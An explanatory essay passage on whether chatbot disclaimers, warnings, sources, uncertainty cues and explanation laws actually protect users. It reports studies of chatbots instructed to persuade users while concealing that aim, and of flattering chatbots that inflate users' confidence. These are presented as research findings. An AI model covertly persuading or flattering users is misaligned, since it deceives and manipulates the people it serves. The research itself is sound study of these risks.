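Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent, but the 1.05 doesn't fit the rest of their results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 68.8 per cent of chest X-rays and over a quarter of the other images. The average for all four models from 2025 is about 10 per cent.

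The decline in text answers looks real under this definition, but the definition excludes advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted that advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they put 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97 per cent of the 908 answers advised consulting a medical professional. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in the earlier tests, explicitly or urgently referred people to a professional in 89 per cent of its answers. These patients had undiagnosed symptoms, so a referral was often the obvious advice. For them, "See a doctor today" is probably more useful than "I am an AI", because it tells them what to do.

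Disclaimer rates also vary greatly with the task. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9 per cent of answers about X-rays of children's hips, while Sharma and colleagues found that its November 2024 version gave none for mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that newer models, tested on back pain, gave health disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of text answers but 28 per cent of answers about images. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions.

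Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they wouldn't have seen any permanent notice on a chatbot's website. A company could have moved its warning from the answers to the bottom of the page. That would still affect users, because a warning is easier to overlook there than inside an answer.

The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. If so, they must believe that disclaimers put some customers off. The results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that specific warnings would put off more. The labels that named the fault made people less likely to come back, while the bare identity notice did not.

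Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting disclaimers may be worthwhile, but general warnings achieved little in experiments, so restoring the old general disclaimer to every answer would probably not protect many patients.

### Could a reminder do harm?

In an opinion paper in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo warned that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could hurt some users. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

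People who form close attachments to chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine, and knowing this doesn't stop them from becoming attached. It may even encourage them to confide in the chatbot, because a machine won't tease them or gossip about them at school or work, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could also be painful for someone who is lonely and feels that only the chatbot supports her. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot, but this case doesn't show that a reminder played any part.

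Laestadius told WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station, that reminders may prompt people to reveal intimate things to a chatbot, and that the law doesn't protect those conversations the way it protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

The argument is plausible but untested. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, it isn't obvious why telling them again should hurt them or make them confide more. The likely explanation is that people can know something without thinking about it, as someone absorbed in a film knows that the characters are played by actors. A reminder in the middle of a painful conversation would then have a very different effect from one at the start. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some situations and do less harm in calmer conversations. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and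 also, according to Michigan State University (2026), on how to phrase them.

The objection is to reminding people that a chatbot isn't a person when they already know it, in the hope that they will become less attached. This doesn't justify hiding what a chatbot is. Someone who can't tell whether she is talking to a person has a good reason to want to know, even if the answer doesn't change how she feels.

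### The same sentence every day

Habituation means gradually responding less to something that keeps recurring. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. People who see the same warning under every answer may likewise stop reading it, just as the California shoppers had stopped reacting to cancer labels.

Ignoring a constant warning can also be sensible. If 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers are wrong and each check takes three minutes, a user who obeys the warning spends an average of an hour finding each error. If only 1 per cent are wrong, each error takes five hours to find. Checking everything therefore becomes less worthwhile as the system improves, even though a single error about a drug dose could be as dangerous as before.

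*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) applies the idea of habituation to AI disclaimers and adds that some people take them as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the system more. Its survey is too small to settle either point. The 52 participants rated short texts with disclaimers in different places, and the placement made no significant difference. Each participant saw only about ten texts, so the survey couldn't measure the effect of months of exposure. The results also give a reason to be cautious about asking people whether a warning influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.26 for texts with a banner at the top and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer.

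The larger experiments were short too. The tissue task took about 14 minutes, Kıyak and colleagues used three cases, and Ibrahim and colleagues studied one conversation per person. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their disclaimers might wear off. Experiments like these could overestimate a warning's lasting benefit, because the warning is new to participants and they know they are being studied. They could also underestimate it, because people might check more carefully if their own health or money were at stake.

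Blanchard and colleagues found that studies of how people use such systems in ordinary life are rare. A company with millions of users could test its warning by removing it for a random half of them for a year and counting how often each half opened the sources behind an answer. It would need to include some answers it knew to be wrong to measure whether people caught more errors, not just whether they checked more. A company that found its warning useless would have little reason to publish the result, so a regulator might have to require the test.

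## Do specific warnings and other designs do better?

A notice can also reveal something users couldn't have guessed, such as what the operator told the chatbot to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared such a notice with one that gives only the chatbot's identity.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers had told the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to admit that it was trying to persuade them. About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both identifying the chatbot as an AI. For the rest, the card also stated that the chatbot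 "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions.

Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and 13.1 points among those who saw only the identity notice. Among those who also saw the instructions, it rose by 6.3 points.

Of the people who saw the identity notice, 98 per cent remembered it. But 98 per cent of the people without a notice also knew they had been talking to an AI, so the notice added almost no new information. Nearly 30 per cent of the people without a notice wrongly remembered seeing one.

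As with the trial on medical students, a failure to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr dealt with this problem by using an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided that they would count the identity notice as practically equivalent to no notice if they could rule out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, they estimated the effect at 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The distances from this estimate to the two limits are

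(3.7 − 0.06) ÷ 1.23 = 3.0 standard errors

(3.7 + 0.06) ÷ 1.23 = 3.1 standard errors

If the true effect were 3.7 points, an estimate this low would occur by chance in fewer than 2 of 1,000 experiments. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.97 to 2.08 points, so the identity notice is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about 2 points, a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The result doesn't cover people who mistake a chatbot for a human, because hardly anyone in this experiment did.

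Showing the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The estimates showed a reduction on all 60 policies. Only 79 per cent of the people who saw this longer card remembered what it revealed. If the card affected only those who remembered, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

The longer card combined several facts, so nobody can tell whether disclosing the chatbot's aim, its method or its instruction to hide that aim mattered most. People might also get used to such cards. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas outside an experiment some people would probably read the card and leave.

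Operators have a reason to avoid this sort of notice. The researchers presented the conversation as part of a campaign for the policy, and people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign could also publish a harmless-looking set of instructions while using a different one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

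### A warning about persuasion in general

Users may not need to see a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models "to persuade or manipulate" and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. This explanation would be true of any chatbot, but unlike "ChatGPT can make mistakes", it names a particular danger.

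Two experiments tested the warning on 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's beliefs by 48 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 37 to 60 per cent.

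The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. Without a warning, beliefs moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the warnings reduced this by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. Orchinik and Rand got 48 per cent by calculating a separate percentage for each topic or style of argument and taking a weighted average, so the result depends on the weights. On the other hand, some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The warnings very probably helped, but the estimate that they cut persuasion by about half is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

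In the second experiment, some participants received the short warning and were also told which way the chatbot would argue. The short warning alone reduced the change in participants' beliefs by 3.2 points, and the warning with the direction reduced it by 3.5, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.86). But the experiment didn't test whether the two warnings were equivalent, and the published figures imply that adding the direction could have increased or decreased the reduction by roughly 3 points, which is nearly the whole effect of the short warning.

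People who learned the direction also dropped out more often (11.6 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent of those without a warning). If the most suspicious people stayed, the warning would look more effective than it was. However, leaving everyone who learned the direction out of the analysis changes the overall reduction only from 48 to 46 per cent.

### Why did labels on flattering chatbots do less?

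The labels that Ibrahim and colleagues put on a flattering chatbot also named a particular fault, but they didn't clearly change what people thought about their own quarrels. The difference between the experiments may be smaller than it seems, because their confidence intervals overlap. Showing people a persuasive chatbot's instructions reduced its effect by 0.25 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.16 to 0.34. The strongest flattery label reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09, with an interval that extends to 0.20.

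If the difference is real, there are several possible explanations. Nobody has compared them by testing both kinds of warning in the same experiment.

One possible explanation is that people resist when they realise that someone is trying to influence them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr partly tested this. People who saw the instructions were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and argued back more. About 15 per cent openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, twice the share among people who saw no notice. But the researchers measured awareness only after people had given their final opinions, so they can't show that awareness caused the resistance. Nobody has tested a similar label for flattery, such as "The operator told this chatbot to take your side."

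People may also resist an unwelcome argument more readily than a compliment. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against what people already believed, while a flattering chatbot supports it. This explanation is untested, though one result counts slightly against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no clear evidence that the instructions provoked more anger or counterargument in people who had initially opposed the policy.

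Flattery seems to be a better explanation than a third possibility, that warnings work better for political opinions, which people may hold loosely, than for personal quarrels. No experiment has compared the two topics directly, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which labels failed to stop flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that labels may give people a false sense of understanding the chatbot, which could make them rely on it more. They didn't test this or their other two suggestions, that flattery works through people's feelings and that people think flattery affects only others.

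### Rejecting errors or rejecting everything

An automated check rated 95.7 per cent of the factual claims made by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot as accurate, so showing people its instructions halved the influence of mostly true information. The notice may still have been useful, since the chatbot gave facts for only one side. But the same kind of notice might also weaken an honest campaign for vaccination. There are no agreed correct opinions about policy, so the experiment can't show whether people ended up with better ones.

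Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring. They leave open whether warnings can make people more discerning instead of just more sceptical, which researchers would need to test using questions with right answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an invented AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The first-person phrases reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised people's accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. The impersonal phrases had smaller effects, which could have been due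 to chance. People without the AI were right 74.2 per cent of the time, so even the first-person phrases only brought AI users close to the accuracy of people without it.

The next year, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment on sources and explanations. An explanation here means details that support the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was again wrong half the time.

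The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI in two experiments. The first three rows come from the later experiment. The last two rows compare answers with and without a statement of uncertainty, among people who sometimes saw such statements.

| Change to the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
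| Adding sources | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |
| Adding sources to an answer with an explanation | 78.2% → 79.9% | 82.8% → 76.9% |
| Adding "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% → 89.2% | 56.4% → 48.0% |
| Adding "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% → 83.1% | 67.2% → 52.0% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so a duty to explain may not protect users from errors. Sources worked best, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Most chatbots already explain their answers, so the third row, where the benefit is smaller, is probably the best guide to what sources would add in practice.

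Statements of uncertainty reduced agreement with right answers as well as wrong ones. Whether they help therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Per 100 answers of each kind, the first-person phrases prevented 8.4 errors and cost 3.0 correct answers. If w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, they improve accuracy only when

8.4 × w > 3.0 × (1 − w)

which means that w must be above 26 per cent. For the impersonal phrases, the threshold is about 43 per cent. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that random hedging would do more harm than good in a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers had in fact added the phrases at random. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was wrong would do better, but it would need a reliable way to tell.

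### When a display of uncertainty replaces checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a language model's estimates of its uncertainty instead of random phrases. They gave 192 people medical questions with fixed answers from the model, half of which were wrong. Some people saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer. Others saw a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest estimated uncertainty.

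None of these displays made people more accurate. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent, and agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. People who saw a score for each step were less likely to check anything outside the chatbot. They clicked a link for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw no scores, and searched the web less. One of them said there was no need to check because the AI had summarised all the key information.

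Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have helped people judge the answers without looking elsewhere. If so, people's accuracy should probably have improved, but it didn't. The model's confidence estimates were part of the problem, since language models are often confident when they are wrong. The researchers deliberately kept this weakness because people would encounter it in real products. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed display can discourage people from checking answers even when it isn't accurate enough to replace checking, but it doesn't show that an accurate display would fail.

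Sources can also go unread. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Participants were right 60 per cent of the time when they clicked and 49 per cent when they didn't, though people who click may be more careful. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of quality. Trusting the links did little harm in this experiment because the researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can also increase trust when they give an answer little support.

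People in the experiment were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself: 70 per cent agreed, compared with 83 per cent when there was no contradiction. One such answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Only three answers had such contradictions, so the sample is small, but software that pointed out contradictions would give users a specific reason for doubt.

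Any design that relies on checking also has to account for people who never check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people consult any source they liked while a chatbot helped them with six questions, and recorded the pages they visited. Whether someone checked depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some people checked everything and others nothing. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm than if it was neutral. People who consulted another AI tended to give better answers, but those who searched the web did not.

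### Telling people where the system fails

A warning that appears only on the types of cases a system handles badly tells people when to be careful. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, using a simulated AI and about 25 people in each group. Participants identified fake hotel reviews, satellite image contents or bird species. The AI was right about 95 per cent of ordinary cases, but only 40 or 20 per cent of those in two difficult categories. Some participants saw a note on the difficult cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

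People with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. They didn't do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without notes. The notes clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six difficult categories, a pair of similar woodpeckers.

The results for fake reviews are especially odd. A review is either real or fake, so where the AI was right only 20 per cent of the time, always choosing the opposite would have been right 80 per cent of the time. Yet people who saw the notes did no better on these reviews than people who didn't. They did better overall than people working alone mainly because they followed the AI more on ordinary reviews, where it was usually right. A specific warning can apparently also reassure people about the cases it doesn't mention, which is useful if the developer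 has found all the serious faults but dangerous if there is one nobody knows about.

These groups were too small to reveal modest benefits. Participants also couldn't look anything up, so a note could tell them to distrust the AI without helping them find the right answer. A doctor who read such a note could often order another test.

### Making people think first

Designers can also delay the AI's suggestion until the user has had time to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

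When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64 per cent of the people who were shown its suggestion straight away followed it, compared with 48 per cent of those who had to take an extra step. In the first group, 8 per cent found the right ingredient, compared with 27 per cent in the second. Among people who worked on the same meals without the AI, 49 per cent found it.

Averaged over all the meals, however, the extra steps made no real difference. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with them and 56 per cent without. Since they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done a little worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent. So even this design, which didn't tell people to distrust anything, seems to have led to some wrong answers where the AI was right. That might be a good trade in medicine if following a wrong suggestion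 did more harm than ignoring a right one.

The extra steps also made the system seem more complicated, and when the AI was wrong, they mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. A hospital that introduced such steps might therefore help its most careful doctors more than the ones it worried about. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in writing with AI. The steps must be disruptive enough to make people think, but too much disruption can overload them and reduce their performance.

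### Intending to check and having to stop

A recent trial of gentler cues shows how hard it is to tell whether people would act on them. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed screenshots of a chatbot to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half saw source labels under the answers and a short message advising them to check authoritative sources and consult professionals when appropriate.

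On a seven-point scale, people who saw these cues reported a slightly stronger intention to check the answers than the others did (an average of 4.72 compared with 4.41), and about the same intention to rely on them (4.97 compared with 5.03). The closest thing to a test of behaviour was whether people opened an optional panel with information about sources. Of those who saw the cues, 42 per cent opened it, compared with 27 per cent of the others, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, chance could explain this gap (p = 0.07). Yu and colleagues point out that opening the panel shows curiosity, not real verification. The trial also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the cues made people more discerning.

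The source labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and didn't lead to real references. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a company that copied the design could make its chatbot look well sourced without giving users a source to check.

Browser warnings are much harder to ignore because they fill the screen and users have to decide whether to continue. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Depending on the browser and the danger, people continued past 9 to 23 per cent of warnings about malicious software and phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. People therefore heeded most of these warnings during everyday browsing, when they were trying to do something else.

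Akhawe and Felt describe an older laboratory study that suggests warnings work better when they interrupt people. Phishing sites fooled 90 per cent of the people who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer and 45 per cent of those who saw one that interrupted them. An interrupting warning in Firefox protected everyone who saw it. The notices under chatbot answers resemble the passive kind.

But interruption alone isn't enough. When a browser couldn't confirm a website's identity, people continued past 33 per cent of Firefox's warnings and 70 per cent of Chrome's. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. Firefox also remembered a user's decision by default, while Chrome showed the same warning again on the next visit. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so we can't tell which difference mattered most, though people in the study did pay less attention to warnings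 they saw more often. These warnings were also often false alarms, because a badly set-up website can trigger one. Warnings about malware and phishing were almost always right.

Laboratory studies had made browser warnings look less effective than this. In those studies, 55 to 80 per cent of participants continued past earlier, similar versions of Firefox's identity warning. In one study, over 40 per cent of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to continue, for example because they felt safe there. Experiments with AI warnings may have the same problem.

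Browser warnings are hard to copy mainly because a browser can check a site against a list of known threats, and nobody has a list of the answers a chatbot will get wrong. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's next 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a detector catches 40 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 right ones. It would interrupt users 135 times, and 95 of those warnings (70 per cent) would be false alarms. Users would soon learn to click past the warnings. Interruptions are more promising for errors that software can confirm, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist.

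## Laws that demand reasons or forbid opaque decisions

An American bank that turns down a loan has to give the applicant its reasons, and a notice that its model sometimes makes mistakes doesn't satisfy the law. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, long before banks used neural networks, and it covers a loan officer's judgement as well as a computer's score. Laws of this kind can stop a lender from using a model it can't explain, though they don't ban machine learning.

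### Is complexity an excuse?

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to give specific reasons, including the main ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or the lender's internal standards. The requirement is meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain themselves, and to help applicants correct a mistake or improve their credit.

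In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, applied the rule to black boxes. Its circular, printed in the Federal Register (2022), concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Failing to understand their own model would be no defence. This amounts to a conditional ban. Rudin's proposed ban would apply only where an interpretable model is equally accurate, but under the CFPB's reading a lender could have to give up a black box that outperforms every alternative.

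The bureau didn't rule out after-the-fact explanations. But it noted in a footnote that they only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later circular on the proper use of sample refusal forms. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

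The withdrawal did not end the duty, because the circular never created it. The bureau had issued the circular as a statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements. The Act and Regulation B still apply, and the regulation's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A court could reach the circular's conclusion from those words alone. But lenders probably have less reason to fear action from the bureau, which leaves more of the enforcement to state attorneys general and applicants who sue.

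### One refusal under the credit rule

Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state the reasons or tell her that she has a right to them.

With a points table, the reasons are easy to find. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each item with the average among people whose totals were at or just above the pass mark. The invented points table gave 30 points for payment record, 15 for a stable address and −25 for a court debt, with a pass mark of 40. Only people with 45 points can pass, so their averages are 30, 15 and 0. An applicant with 30, 15 and −25 falls short only on the court debt, by 25 points, so the letter must mention it.

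A neural network doesn't give separate points for each item, so the lender needs another way to choose the reasons. The bureau accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the methods it describes. The lender might change one fact at a time and rerun the model. The table shows the results for the three invented models that illustrated SHAP. The applicant has an unpaid court debt and a short credit history, and the lender accepts predicted risks of up to 25 per cent.

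| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her risk now | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Without the court debt | 25% (accepted) | 30% (refused) | 40% (refused) |
| With a longer credit history | 25% (accepted) | 30% (refused) | 50% (refused) |
| With both changes | 15% (accepted) | 5% (accepted) | 10% (accepted) |

Under models A and B, each change lowers her risk a lot, so the lender can name both problems. Under model C, neither change helps on its own, so this method would give the lender no reasons to list in the letter. A letter based on SHAP would name only the court debt and leave out the short history, which is enough for a refusal by itself under this model. Since the lender can't omit a principal reason, it should probably name both problems here too.

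An accurate letter could therefore read "unpaid court debt, length of credit history" under all three models. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why either fact counted against her. The bureau's example of an acceptable reason is "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The applicant can learn from the letter which records to check for mistakes, but not whether paying the debt would get her the loan.

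The rule is stricter about unusual data. If the model marks an applicant down for the age of her car, the refusal letter must say so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form. If the model passes her but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons given must come from what the officer considered.

A model with very many inputs may be impossible to summarise in a letter. The bureau doesn't set a maximum number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If 200 facts had each added a tenth of a percentage point to her risk, any four of them would account for only 0.4 of the 20 points, so she could be given four true reasons and still know almost nothing about why the bank refused her.

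To defend its letter, a lender with a black box would in practice need to keep the model version it used, the applicant's data and some evidence that the stated factors drove the result. The lender with a points table could show how the applicant's points were added up.

### Software that a doctor can check

American law on medical software rewards openness without requiring it. In 2016 Congress excluded some programs that advise health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, so their makers can sell them without the FDA's review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on which programs qualify. A program must meet four conditions:

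- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't direct it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the program.

A program that fails one of these tests is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. A maker can therefore either let doctors check the program's reasoning or submit it to the FDA. This should suit people who would judge systems by tested results fairly well, since an opaque program can still reach patients if the evidence for it is good enough.

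To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the program's inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and give the doctor relevant information about the individual patient, including which data are missing. They apply however complex or proprietary the software is. The agency lists machine learning among the approaches a maker might describe, so a neural network could in principle qualify.

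In one example from the FDA (2026), a program that recommends options for following up a mammogram fails only the fourth condition. It uses the patient's records and the radiologist's report. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has enough time to consider its advice. But the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information the program uses, says too little about the data for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their patients, and doesn't show which variables most influenced a recommendation.

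The first two faults come from secrecy, and the maker could fix them by publishing more. The third may come from complexity. If the program is a neural network, its maker would probably need an after-the-fact explanation to identify the key variables. The FDA sets no standard for how accurately such an explanation must reflect the program's workings, whereas the CFPB at least warned lenders to check theirs.

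The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, consider the treatment of single recommendations the most important change. Under the 2022 guidance, only programs that offered a list of options could avoid regulation. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets all the other conditions. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

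The old rule gave makers a reason to pad a list with options that no sensible doctor would choose. But a single recommendation gives a busy doctor less to compare, and the FDA warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. The new policy depends heavily on the fourth condition to prevent that overreliance.

The agency doesn't think a doctor can independently review a recommendation when she must act quickly. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack might escape regulation, but one that predicts an attack in the next 24 hours would be a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but didn't change the overall approach or settle which decisions count as urgent.

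An interpretable model is not exempt in such cases. The hypothetical program that predicts cardiac arrests in intensive care from five familiar measurements would be a device, just like the opaque program that uses hundreds. So would any program that reads X-rays, however simple its workings. The FDA's test concerns whether a particular doctor can check a particular recommendation in the time she has, which is a more practical question than whether the model is a black box.

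### What a European lender must explain

EU data protection law requires more than the American letter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a woman who had been denied a phone contract was entitled to understand which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that a firm must explain the process even if it is complex.

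The court also ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that trade secrets normally override the right to an explanation.

A lender could follow the court's suggestion and explain how different data would have changed the result. The applicant with the court debt would then learn whether paying it off would have been enough, which she can't learn from the American letter. But the court also requires the firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a few results from altered applications may not meet that requirement. The court didn't settle how a firm with a very large network could meet it.

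This right depends on the GDPR's rule about decisions made entirely by machine. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign the refusal.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act adds two duties for companies that build high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. They must design the systems to be transparent enough that the businesses and public bodies using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks, which in lending go to the bank rather than the applicant.

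Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The system must be in one of the listed areas, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions in which a human has the final say. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will probably be used mainly in cases the GDPR doesn't cover.

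Neither article requires a system to be interpretable. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and they want the law to set measurable standards. The criticism seems fair, because a company could argue that a neural network with good instructions and an after-the-fact explanation is "sufficiently transparent", while Rudin would say that a bank can interpret the output properly only if the model is interpretable.

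In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and companies faced higher compliance costs than lawmakers had expected.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for listed areas such as credit and employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
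| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

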